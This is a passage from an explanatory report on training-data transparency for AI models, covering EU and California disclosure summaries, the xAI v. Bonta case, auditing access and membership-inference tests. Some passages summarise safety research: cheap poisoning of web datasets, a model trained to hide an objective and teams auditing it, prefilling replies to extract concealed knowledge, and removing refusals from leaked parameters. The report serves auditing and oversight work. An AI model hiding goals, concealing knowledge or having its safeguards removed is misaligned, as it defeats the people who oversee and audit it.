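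AIAL found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawls. OpenAI, for example, supplied a narrative instead of a list. The Commission's wording is partly to blame. The template calls for a list of domain names and gives "example.com" as a sample entry, but the accompanying notice describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form". MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

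In one entry, OpenAI names its own crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded only in December 2015. The earlier date may refer to the age of some pages, or to material that someone else gathered for OpenAI. In its California statement, OpenAI says its data collection began in about 2018. These dates are inconsistent, and readers have no way to find out which is right.

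Suppose Astra has written that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a user who doubts it opens this summary. The corpus includes web pages and reference works, so the date may well have come from one of them, but it may equally have come from text that GPT-5.5 wrote. The user could search Common Crawl for pages about the tower, but would not know whether OpenAI had kept them. The summary also does not allow anyone to count the documents that mention both the tower and the date, the kind of count that Kandpal and colleagues linked to accuracy.

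The collection date is more helpful, though for a different kind of question. A user who asks who runs a ministry, and knows that the minister changed in late September 2026, can conclude that Astra did not learn the new name from data collected by 6 August. Unless the assistant has searched the web, its answer is probably out of date. The date gives the user a reason to doubt that answer, but it would not support an answer about events in 1962.

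### Another closed developer and an open one

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) ticks the same top ranges for text and images and also names Common Crawl. Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI in some areas, answering "yes" to the question about commercial licences and stating that part of the corpus comes from physical texts it acquired. It is vaguer about synthetic data, giving kinds of model where OpenAI gives names. It also describes its crawled sites by type, adding only that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. This summary would not help the user with the Space Needle question any more than OpenAI's would.

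The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, the latest version of the Swiss open model. It puts the amount of text at 17 trillion tokens and lists the large datasets, with a link and licence for each. One is FineWeb-2, a filtered selection from Common Crawl in more than 1,000 languages. The institute says it removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies dating back to 2013. Someone with enough storage could download the datasets and search them for the tower. In July, some of the material was still to be released, including the code that prepared the text for version 1.5.

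The institute also left parts of the form blank, ticking "yes" for crawlers and for synthetic data without giving details of either. In August, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) scored the summary at 100 per cent for its section on public datasets and about 2 per cent for transparency on crawled data. The low score for crawled data pulled the overall grades down to C and C+, which AIAL has since raised to B+ and A+. That score was fair as a judgement of the form, but the user with the Space Needle question would gain far more from datasets they can open than from full answers about crawlers.

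AIAL gives each summary two grades, using a method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
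| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* explains why OpenAI's summary for that model received the same grades as its summary for Astra. OpenAI followed the template's structure and lost points mainly for general statements where the Commission encourages detail. AIAL found no summary for the two sister models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI lists "GPT-5.6" as a source of Astra's synthetic data without specifying the version, so readers may be unable to trace that data back any further.

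### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have compared developers' disclosures since 2023, before either law applied. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, each of which is something a developer could disclose about its models, their data or their use. The team asks companies to report on themselves, and 30 per cent of those it contacted in 2025 agreed, down from 74 per cent the year before. For 6 of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, the researchers instead collected the public information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

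The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though the project's website gives 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The fall may overstate the decline in disclosure. The team changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged between 48 and 50, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. All nine had also appeared in the 2024 edition, and two, IBM and Writer, improved. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29. These are large drops to attribute to stricter scoring, but Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report.

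The results on training data are steadier, with companies scoring poorly in all three editions of the Index, regardless of the indicators used. Shen and colleagues count ten indicators on data, covering matters such as its size, composition and curation and whether it includes copyrighted or personal content. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data. Developers of open-weight models did better overall than developers of closed models, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which have all released model weights, finished in the bottom half.

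The Index and the European summaries can also give different impressions of the same company. IBM received the highest score in the Index's history, but a year later, in December 2026, AIAL could not find a European summary for four models in IBM's Granite family.

### What disclosure laws can achieve

Shen and colleagues argue that laws of this kind fall short in three ways. One is the specification gap, a mismatch between a law's aims and the information it requires. For example, a novelist may want to know whether OpenAI trained on her book. The European and Californian laws don't entitle her to an answer, because they require descriptions of the data, and she would need at least the ability to query it.

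The enforcement gap concerns whether companies make the required disclosures and whether those disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues examine American food labels, which inspired many proposals about AI. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about filtered data are much harder for outsiders to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure.

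The European Commission says that the AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Developers also have a motive to stay vague, because admitting to using copyrighted or personal data invites lawsuits, which could cost them much more than a penalty of $2,500.

Shen and colleagues use the term "impact gap" to mean that disclosure may change neither what developers do nor what the public understands. Their evidence comes largely from other fields, such as mortgage lending, where disclosure forms overwhelm American borrowers. The European summaries of the leading closed models are only months old, so it is too early to judge their effect.

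Orr objects that even a complete list of contents would not explain why a developer included some material and left out the rest. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers select pages, and Orr cites research showing that such selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A model trained on such pages might answer a question about a landmark in Seattle well but one about a town in rural Laos badly. An auditor who knew the selection rules could predict a model's likely weaknesses and test for them. This is a good argument for disclosing reasons as well as contents, although it concerns the model in general, not any single answer.

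These laws were designed for purposes other than making a model's answers accurate. The Commission's notice lists copyright first, then data protection, followed by discrimination and cultural diversity, scientific research and fair competition. It mentions consumer protection only in passing and does not mention the accuracy of a model's answers. Four of California's twelve points concern intellectual property, licences, and personal or consumer information. OpenAI's form for Astra reflects these priorities. It states three times that the company follows publishers' opt-out instructions and never mentions factual accuracy. It would therefore be unreasonable to fault the summary for not helping readers check a fact such as a date.

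The summaries serve even copyright holders poorly, however. A newspaper publisher can't tell from OpenAI's form whether the company crawled its site. Open Future doubts that full lists of domains would help individuals much, because it expects every large developer to draw on more or less the whole public web, which would make the lists nearly identical. No large closed developer has yet published a list that could test this prediction. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped sites that don't appear in a summary, but this is voluntary.

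## Why do developers keep corpora and model internals closed, and who can get in?

Developers have several reasons for publishing so little, and some of them are good. Most are reasons not to show the corpus or the parameters to everybody, including rivals and attackers, but they don't rule out an inspector who works on the developer's own computers and signs a confidentiality agreement.

### Trade secrets and xAI v. Bonta

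xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is the fullest public statement of the trade-secret argument. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's AI training data law, AB 2013, took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued.

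xAI argues that models differ largely because of their data. Suppose most developers train on the websites of federal and state courts, and one of them also uses Justia, a less obvious legal source. That developer's model may answer legal questions better, but only until rivals learn the name and collect the same pages. xAI says that the size of its datasets would likewise show rivals what they lack, and its cleaning methods would show which data it found useful. A list can therefore be valuable even if every item on it is public, and xAI cites a federal ruling in California that a novel combination of public sources can be a trade secret.

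The company made three constitutional claims:

- **Fifth Amendment.** The government may not take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984. xAI says that forced publication destroys a secret completely and that California offers nothing in return. It adds that it began investing in its data in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.
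- **First Amendment.** xAI says that California is forcing it to speak, and is favouring some viewpoints by exempting systems for security, aviation and national defence. It wants courts to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass.
- **Fourteenth Amendment.** A law must give fair notice of what it requires. xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

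xAI also argues that consumers can't judge a model from the sources or sizes of its datasets, and learn more from tests of its answers. For someone who doubts one date, the first half of this is right, since OpenAI's summary for Astra gave no help with the Space Needle. But a test score describes a model's answers in general, so it wouldn't settle the date either.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which weakened xAI's case, according to Mondaq. But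 OpenAI's summary is so short that it may only show how little a developer can publish without penalty.

The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts on the other two claims. Bernal classed the summaries as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly. Under the test he chose, California must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough for their purposes. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information. But he also wrote that the case might later reveal "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries", and that xAI had "a distinct possibility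 of prevailing". On vagueness, he found the list of twelve topics clear enough and noted that xAI itself used the word "dataset" with ease.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where the case is No. 26-1591, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Bonta answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

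Outside groups filed briefs in his support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and stressed that the law doesn't make developers disclose the datasets themselves. In a second brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers at Legal Advocates, warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that a win for xAI on free speech would give companies "a roadmap" for attacking every other state law on AI transparency.

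The judges heard the appeal on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November, and until it does, developers must still post their summaries. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, because Bernal has paused the main case and no court has made a final ruling on the constitutional claims.

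Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish information, but it doesn't justify refusing all access. xAI itself objected that California gave it no way to mark information as confidential. It also cited protective orders in copyright cases, including *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, as proof that courts regard training data as valuable. These orders let the opposing side examine secret material without making it public.

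### Copyright

If developers published lists of the books and articles they train on, the owners of those works would know whom to sue, and American courts have not agreed on whether such training is lawful. In what appears to be the first federal appeals court decision on the question, the Third Circuit held on 29 September that Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had no fair-use defence for training a legal research tool on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, a rival service (The Legal 500, *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense*, 2026). The court refused on 2 December to reconsider (Moreno, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*, 2026).

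The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that Meta, by contrast, persuaded a federal judge in California that its training on the work of 13 authors was fair, and that the authors then sought permission to appeal.

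Lawsuits over training data can cost enough to explain why developers are cautious about disclosing it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Fear of lawsuits explains why developers stay silent, but it is a poor reason to let them. A better reason for withholding a corpus is that posting it online distributes copies of everything in it, and a court that allows a company to train on a novel has not also allowed it to give the novel away. Even if a developer can't publish the text, it can still name the works or let someone search them under supervision.

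### Personal data and supplier contracts

Text scraped from the web includes names, home addresses and posts on medical forums. If a developer published it as a searchable collection, anyone could look up a neighbour and might find pages the neighbour had since deleted. The developer could remove a person's data from its own copy on request, but not from the thousands of copies others had downloaded. The privacy objection is strongest for chatbot conversations, which OpenAI lists among Astra's sources, because people may tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor. Fully open developers avoid much of this problem by using text that was already public and filtering it.

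Secrecy can also hide harm to the people in the data. Whitmer and Rashkovich cite a widely used dataset, behind one of the first successful text-to-image models, that contained child sexual abuse material. Outside researchers found the material because they could inspect the dataset. Such a dataset should clearly not be open to everyone, but if nobody had been given access, the material might have gone unnoticed.

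Contracts with data suppliers can also keep developers from publishing a corpus. A news agency that sells its archive to an AI developer would have little left to sell if the developer put the archive online. The agency may also want to hide the price and terms from its next customer. An auditor could search the archive without publishing it or revealing those terms, so developers could negotiate permission for such searches before they sign.

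### Misuse and security

Attackers can use a detailed list of training sources to decide where to plant false text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets made up of links to web images. Some of the linked domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users would download. Controlling 0.01 per cent of one such dataset would have cost about $60. This supports keeping exact web addresses from the public until a crawl is finished. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the general subjects of a corpus or to refuse to let an auditor look for planted text.

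Security is a stronger reason for protecting the parameters. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy. This is a good reason not to publish a highly capable model's parameters, but an inspector can still study them on the developer's servers.

### Size

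Developers can also argue that a modern corpus is too large for anyone to examine. OpenAI says Astra's text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, which is about 7.5 trillion words at 0.75 words a token. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 57,000 years to read that many words. A team of 250,000 people working 2,000 hours each could finish in a year.

That rules out reading by people, but a program can still search the text. At four bytes a token, the text takes up 40 terabytes. A program reading 200 megabytes a second from a single disk would get through it in a little over two days, and reading from a hundred disks at once would take about half an hour. With an index, like the one behind OLMoTrace, the program doesn't have to reread the text for every question. Size does make a corpus expensive to host for the public, but the developer has already stored and processed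 it at least once to train the model.

### Products that keep changing

People use language models through products such as ChatGPT and Grok, whose answers depend on more than one fixed set of parameters. A product may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, add pages from a web search, and insert hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. The developer can change any of these overnight, so an auditor may spend months studying a model that the product no longer uses.

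In May 2025, for example, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then began publishing Grok's prompts. Searching Grok's training corpus would not have revealed that change.

This difficulty does not justify secrecy. For each answer, developers could record the model version, the hidden instructions and any retrieved pages, and show that record to the user or an auditor. Without it, someone checking the answer might search the wrong corpus, even if that corpus is fully open.

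### What an outsider can learn from answers alone

Most outside testers reach a closed model through an API, which returns the answer and sometimes the probabilities of a few of the most likely next tokens. A tester might then see how much more likely the model rated "1962" than "1964", but the activations that produced those probabilities stay on the servers.

Most methods for studying a model's internals need direct access to its activations or parameters, and questioning the model through a text box is no substitute. To find out which layer carries the date, a researcher records activations, changes some of them during the computation and checks whether the answer changes. Other methods calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the answer.

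Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any question | Measure errors and look for questions that cause them |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | Also see some of the alternatives the model weighed |
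| White-box | Parameters, activations and the ability to train the model further | Trace a computation, alter it, or bring out suppressed behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check how the developer built the model and choose better tests |

Some researchers argue that auditors with only black-box access miss failures that white-box methods would expose. To address security concerns, they suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a special interface or on the developer's premises, without being able to copy the parameters.

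Later experiments support part of this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped.

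Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect less from access to internals in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to conceal facts, then compared ways of extracting them. In most of their tests, the best technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters, only an interface that lets users start the reply.

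Outsiders can do a lot about factual errors without access to a model's internals. Using only the answers of four closed models, Kalai and colleagues measured the models' error rates and found a check that removed many of the wrong answers. An auditor needs white-box access to learn why a model gives a wrong date, or whether its activations contain a warning that its wording does not.

### Courts, regulators and embedded evaluators

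Outsiders have gained the most access to closed corpora through the courts. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and OpenAI later gave the newspaper's lawyers and experts two virtual machines (simulated computers) on which they could search its training data for Times articles. They had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024. That month, they told the court, OpenAI engineers erased their search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the file names and folder structure. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, but it shows how much inspectors depend on the company they are inspecting.

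Inspection during a lawsuit can show whether particular works are in a corpus, but it covers only the parties' dispute, and the results may stay confidential. The Times also complained in its lawsuit about inaccurate answers, in which the chatbots attributed invented claims to the newspaper. Its evidence was those answers, which it could get without inspecting the corpus.

The European Commission can see more than the public summary. Under the AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, and must give it to the AI Office on request. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its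 source code, through an interface or other technical means. Officials must protect any trade secrets they see.

The Commission may run these evaluations to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act's accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not to general-purpose models. The Commission would therefore be unlikely to evaluate a chatbot for often giving wrong dates, although officials could ask how its developer removed unreliable sources.

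Developers have also offered access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators could search the corpus and record activations if their terms allow it. But Amodei proposed them as a step towards controlling the pace of AI development, so they would have little reason to spend time on ordinary factual mistakes.

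## Can outsiders check what a closed model was trained on?

People can still query a model when neither a court nor the developer has given them access to its training data. Models behave slightly differently on text they were trained on, and researchers use this difference in a test called membership inference, which checks whether a given document was a "member" of the training corpus.

### How the test works

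Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a model was trained on its 1962 article about the opening of the Space Needle. A tester runs the article through the model and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each next token in the article. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss on the article. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.1 it would be 2.30. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss suggests that the article was in the training data.

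An article can also have a low loss just because it is full of stock phrases. Testers often correct for this by running the article through a reference model that was probably not trained on it. If the loss is 2.1 on the model being tested and 2.4 on the reference model, the difference is −0.3. The tester chooses a threshold, say −0.2, and flags every text whose difference is below it.

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. A stricter threshold reduces both. Researchers compare tests across all thresholds using the AUC, which is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

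A test can do better than guessing and still be useless for a single document. Suppose it flags 12 per cent of texts in the training corpus and 10 per cent of other texts, and the newspaper tries it on 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the corpus. It will flag about 12 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. A flagged article has a 12 per cent chance of having been in the corpus, up from 10 per cent before the test. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends judging tests by the share of training texts they detect while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1 per cent of other texts. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

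### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five versions of the test on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection with a held-back portion, so the researchers could compare texts used in training with similar texts that were not. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for everything except computer code.

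Duan and colleagues suggested two reasons for this. First, developers train on huge corpora and go through most of the text only about once, which leaves little trace in the model. Second, unseen texts share much of their wording with seen ones. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. When they changed a few words in texts that the models had seen, the tests classed the altered texts as unseen with high confidence.

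Some researchers had reported much better results, but often by comparing old texts with new ones. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after 2022. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted these pages without using a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a simple program based only on which words each page contained identified 94.7 per cent of the members, compared with 43.2 per cent for the best published membership test. Their programs also beat the published results on seven other test sets.

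Stronger tests do find a signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on random parts of a web corpus, so that for each text they could compare models trained on it with models that were not. Using 128 reference models for each test, they reached an AUC of at most 0.699 under ordinary training conditions, and only 0.553 on the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be members for one model, 713 were. Few outsiders could afford this method against a large model, since 128 reference models would cost about $350 million at the $2.75 million that Ai2 reported for Olmo 3.

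*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an ideal experiment. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model with one billion parameters. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document from each pair to insert into the training data. Ai2's own run, which used the same data without the inserted documents, showed how the model would have behaved without them.

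Even with this reference model, which no outsider has for a closed model, the basic test caught only 3.8 per cent of documents seen once in training, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of text raised that to 31.4 per cent. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance. The test did much better on repeated documents, catching most research papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times. An outsider is therefore more likely to detect an article that many websites copied than one that appeared once.

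### Why a flagged text is not proof

Before accusing a developer, the newspaper would have to show that its test rarely flags articles the developer did not use. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can show this for a commercial model. The false-positive rate depends on how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the article out. To find out, the newspaper would need the rest of the corpus, the training method and the money to train the model again.

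Testers try to get around this by measuring how often the test flags other texts that the model cannot have been trained on. They can use articles published after the model's cutoff date, but the WikiMIA results showed that these differ from older articles in subject and vocabulary. Unpublished drafts are closer to the published text, but they can also mislead, as Zhang and colleagues explain with a thought experiment. In it, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries about Harry Potter, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the version that uses his name.

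This also happened with real documents in the OLMo experiment. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data became more probable too, because the model had trained on similar papers. That increase was nearly twice as large as the further increase from inserting a paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, pointed out that an accused developer could use such false alarms to discredit the test in court.

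In practice, the tester also can't compute the loss for a closed model, because closed services don't return the probability of every token in the article.

### Testing a whole collection

A publisher often cares more about its archive than about one article. Each article gives a weak, noisy signal, but averaging over many articles cancels much of the noise. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That figure again assumes Ai2's matching run as the reference, and the tester would need 87 pairs with the last checkpoint published before that stage of training.

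This approach is called dataset inference. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe a version for language models:

1. The author supplies the suspected texts and a set of similar texts that were never published. The tester splits each set in half.
2. The tester runs many membership tests on the first halves and fits a formula that gives most weight to the tests that tell the two sets apart.
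3. The tester applies the formula to the second halves and checks whether the difference in average scores is too large to be chance.

With about 1,000 texts, this method detected training on every part of the Pile the researchers tried, and it raised no false alarms when they compared two unseen sets. Their threshold was a p-value of 0.1, which is a loose standard for accusing a company because chance alone would produce such a difference up to one time in ten. They could also use the Pile's held-back texts, which make ideal comparisons, whereas a novelist has only drafts, which are open to the Harry Potter objection.

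Even a positive result for the archive would not show that the 1962 article was in the corpus. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats identifying which documents produced such a result as a separate task, which also relies on similar texts confirmed to be absent from the corpus.

### Planted markers

Publishers who plan ahead don't need comparison texts. Before putting a page online, the newspaper picks one of 1,000 random codes and hides it in the page's source, where a crawler may collect it but readers won't see it. Later it measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes. If the developer never trained on the page, nothing distinguishes the real code from the other 999, so it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking among the ten with the lowest loss. In general, if the newspaper accepts a rank in the top *k* of *N* codes as proof, the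 chance of a false accusation is at most *k*/*N*. Zhang and colleagues consider this a sound test because the newspaper can bound the false-positive rate without retraining a model.

However, the method doesn't work for pages that were published without a code, and a developer may remove hidden text when it cleans the data. A code that the model is trained on only once may also have too little effect on the model to detect.

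Other markers are part of the wording. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a method that substitutes certain words throughout a text. In one test, six texts per group were enough to detect the marked material. But the model in that test was fine-tuned on the texts, which came from one of the eight test sets that Das and colleagues found faulty. The result is weak evidence that the method would work on a huge pre-training corpus.

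### When a model recites its training data

Outsiders get much stronger evidence if a model writes out a long, distinctive passage that the user did not supply, because no model would produce pages of a particular novel by luck. This is called memorisation. The Space Needle sentence is far too short and common to count as this kind of evidence.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised some books about ten times as extensively as the researchers had estimated in the worst case. The researchers recovered nearly all of one book from Llama 3.1 70B.

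Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial models of 2025. They recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. They tried to extract eleven copyrighted books in all, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less of the book.

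Recovering most of a novel from a model is strong evidence that its text was in the corpus, though it doesn't show where the developer got it. Failing to recover a text doesn't show that it was absent. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4 per cent recovered from it may reflect its safeguards more than what it memorized. Models also fail to reproduce most of what they train on. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713 training examples that their test had correctly identified, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

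### Checking a developer's list

If a developer publishes a list of its training sources, outsiders can test whether it used them by comparing the model's loss on texts from each source with its loss on similar unseen texts. Pooling many texts makes the test more reliable, but the result won't show how much of a source the developer used.

Checking that the list leaves nothing out is much harder, as Shen and colleagues warn, and the size of a modern corpus adds to the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's training text has more than 10 trillion tokens, so an undisclosed collection of 10 billion would make up less than 0.1 per cent of it. That collection could contain anything from pirated novels to posts on medical forums. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 possible collections, five of which the developer secretly used, with a test that catches 80 per cent of the collections used and wrongly flags 5 per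 cent of the others. The tester should expect to find four of the five, along with about 50 false alarms, and will miss any collection the developer used that is not among the 1,000.

Omissions are even harder to detect when training text has been rewritten. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased text may keep sensitive information but no longer match the original. Astra was also trained on text written by earlier OpenAI models, so it may have learned from a source that was never in its own corpus.

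### Proofs that need the developer's help

A developer willing to cooperate can offer better evidence, most simply through a cryptographic commitment. Before training, the developer runs the corpus through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing one word of the corpus changes the code, so the developer can't later show inspectors a cleaner version without being caught. Computing the code takes little more work than reading the corpus once. But the commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained on that corpus, or that it used no other data.

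*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method, proof-of-training-data, for checking what a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier the training data, its order, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier reruns a few randomly chosen segments of training and checks whether each produces roughly the next checkpoint. Another check needs less computation. Models memorize recent data best, so each checkpoint should have an unusually low loss on the data listed just before it.

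Based on Ai2's cost figure, repeating 1 per cent of Olmo 3's training would cost about $27,500, which a regulator could afford. However, if a developer added secret data to one of 1,000 stretches of training, a verifier who repeated ten of them would have only a 1 per cent chance of picking the one with the secret data. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is far smaller than current commercial models.

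A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show mathematically that training on the committed corpus produced the model, without revealing anything else about either. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Banaei and colleagues repeated a 23,852-step stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. At 15 minutes per step, proving that many steps would take more than eight months, even for a network a hundredth of OLMo 2 1B's size.

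## What can a user learn about one answer when the whole corpus is open?

Anyone can search a fully open model's corpus to find out whether the model was trained on a text, instead of guessing from its behaviour. These models are therefore the most favourable case for the proposal. If a user can't judge the Space Needle answer with one of them, more disclosure from OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to help.

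### Models with open corpora

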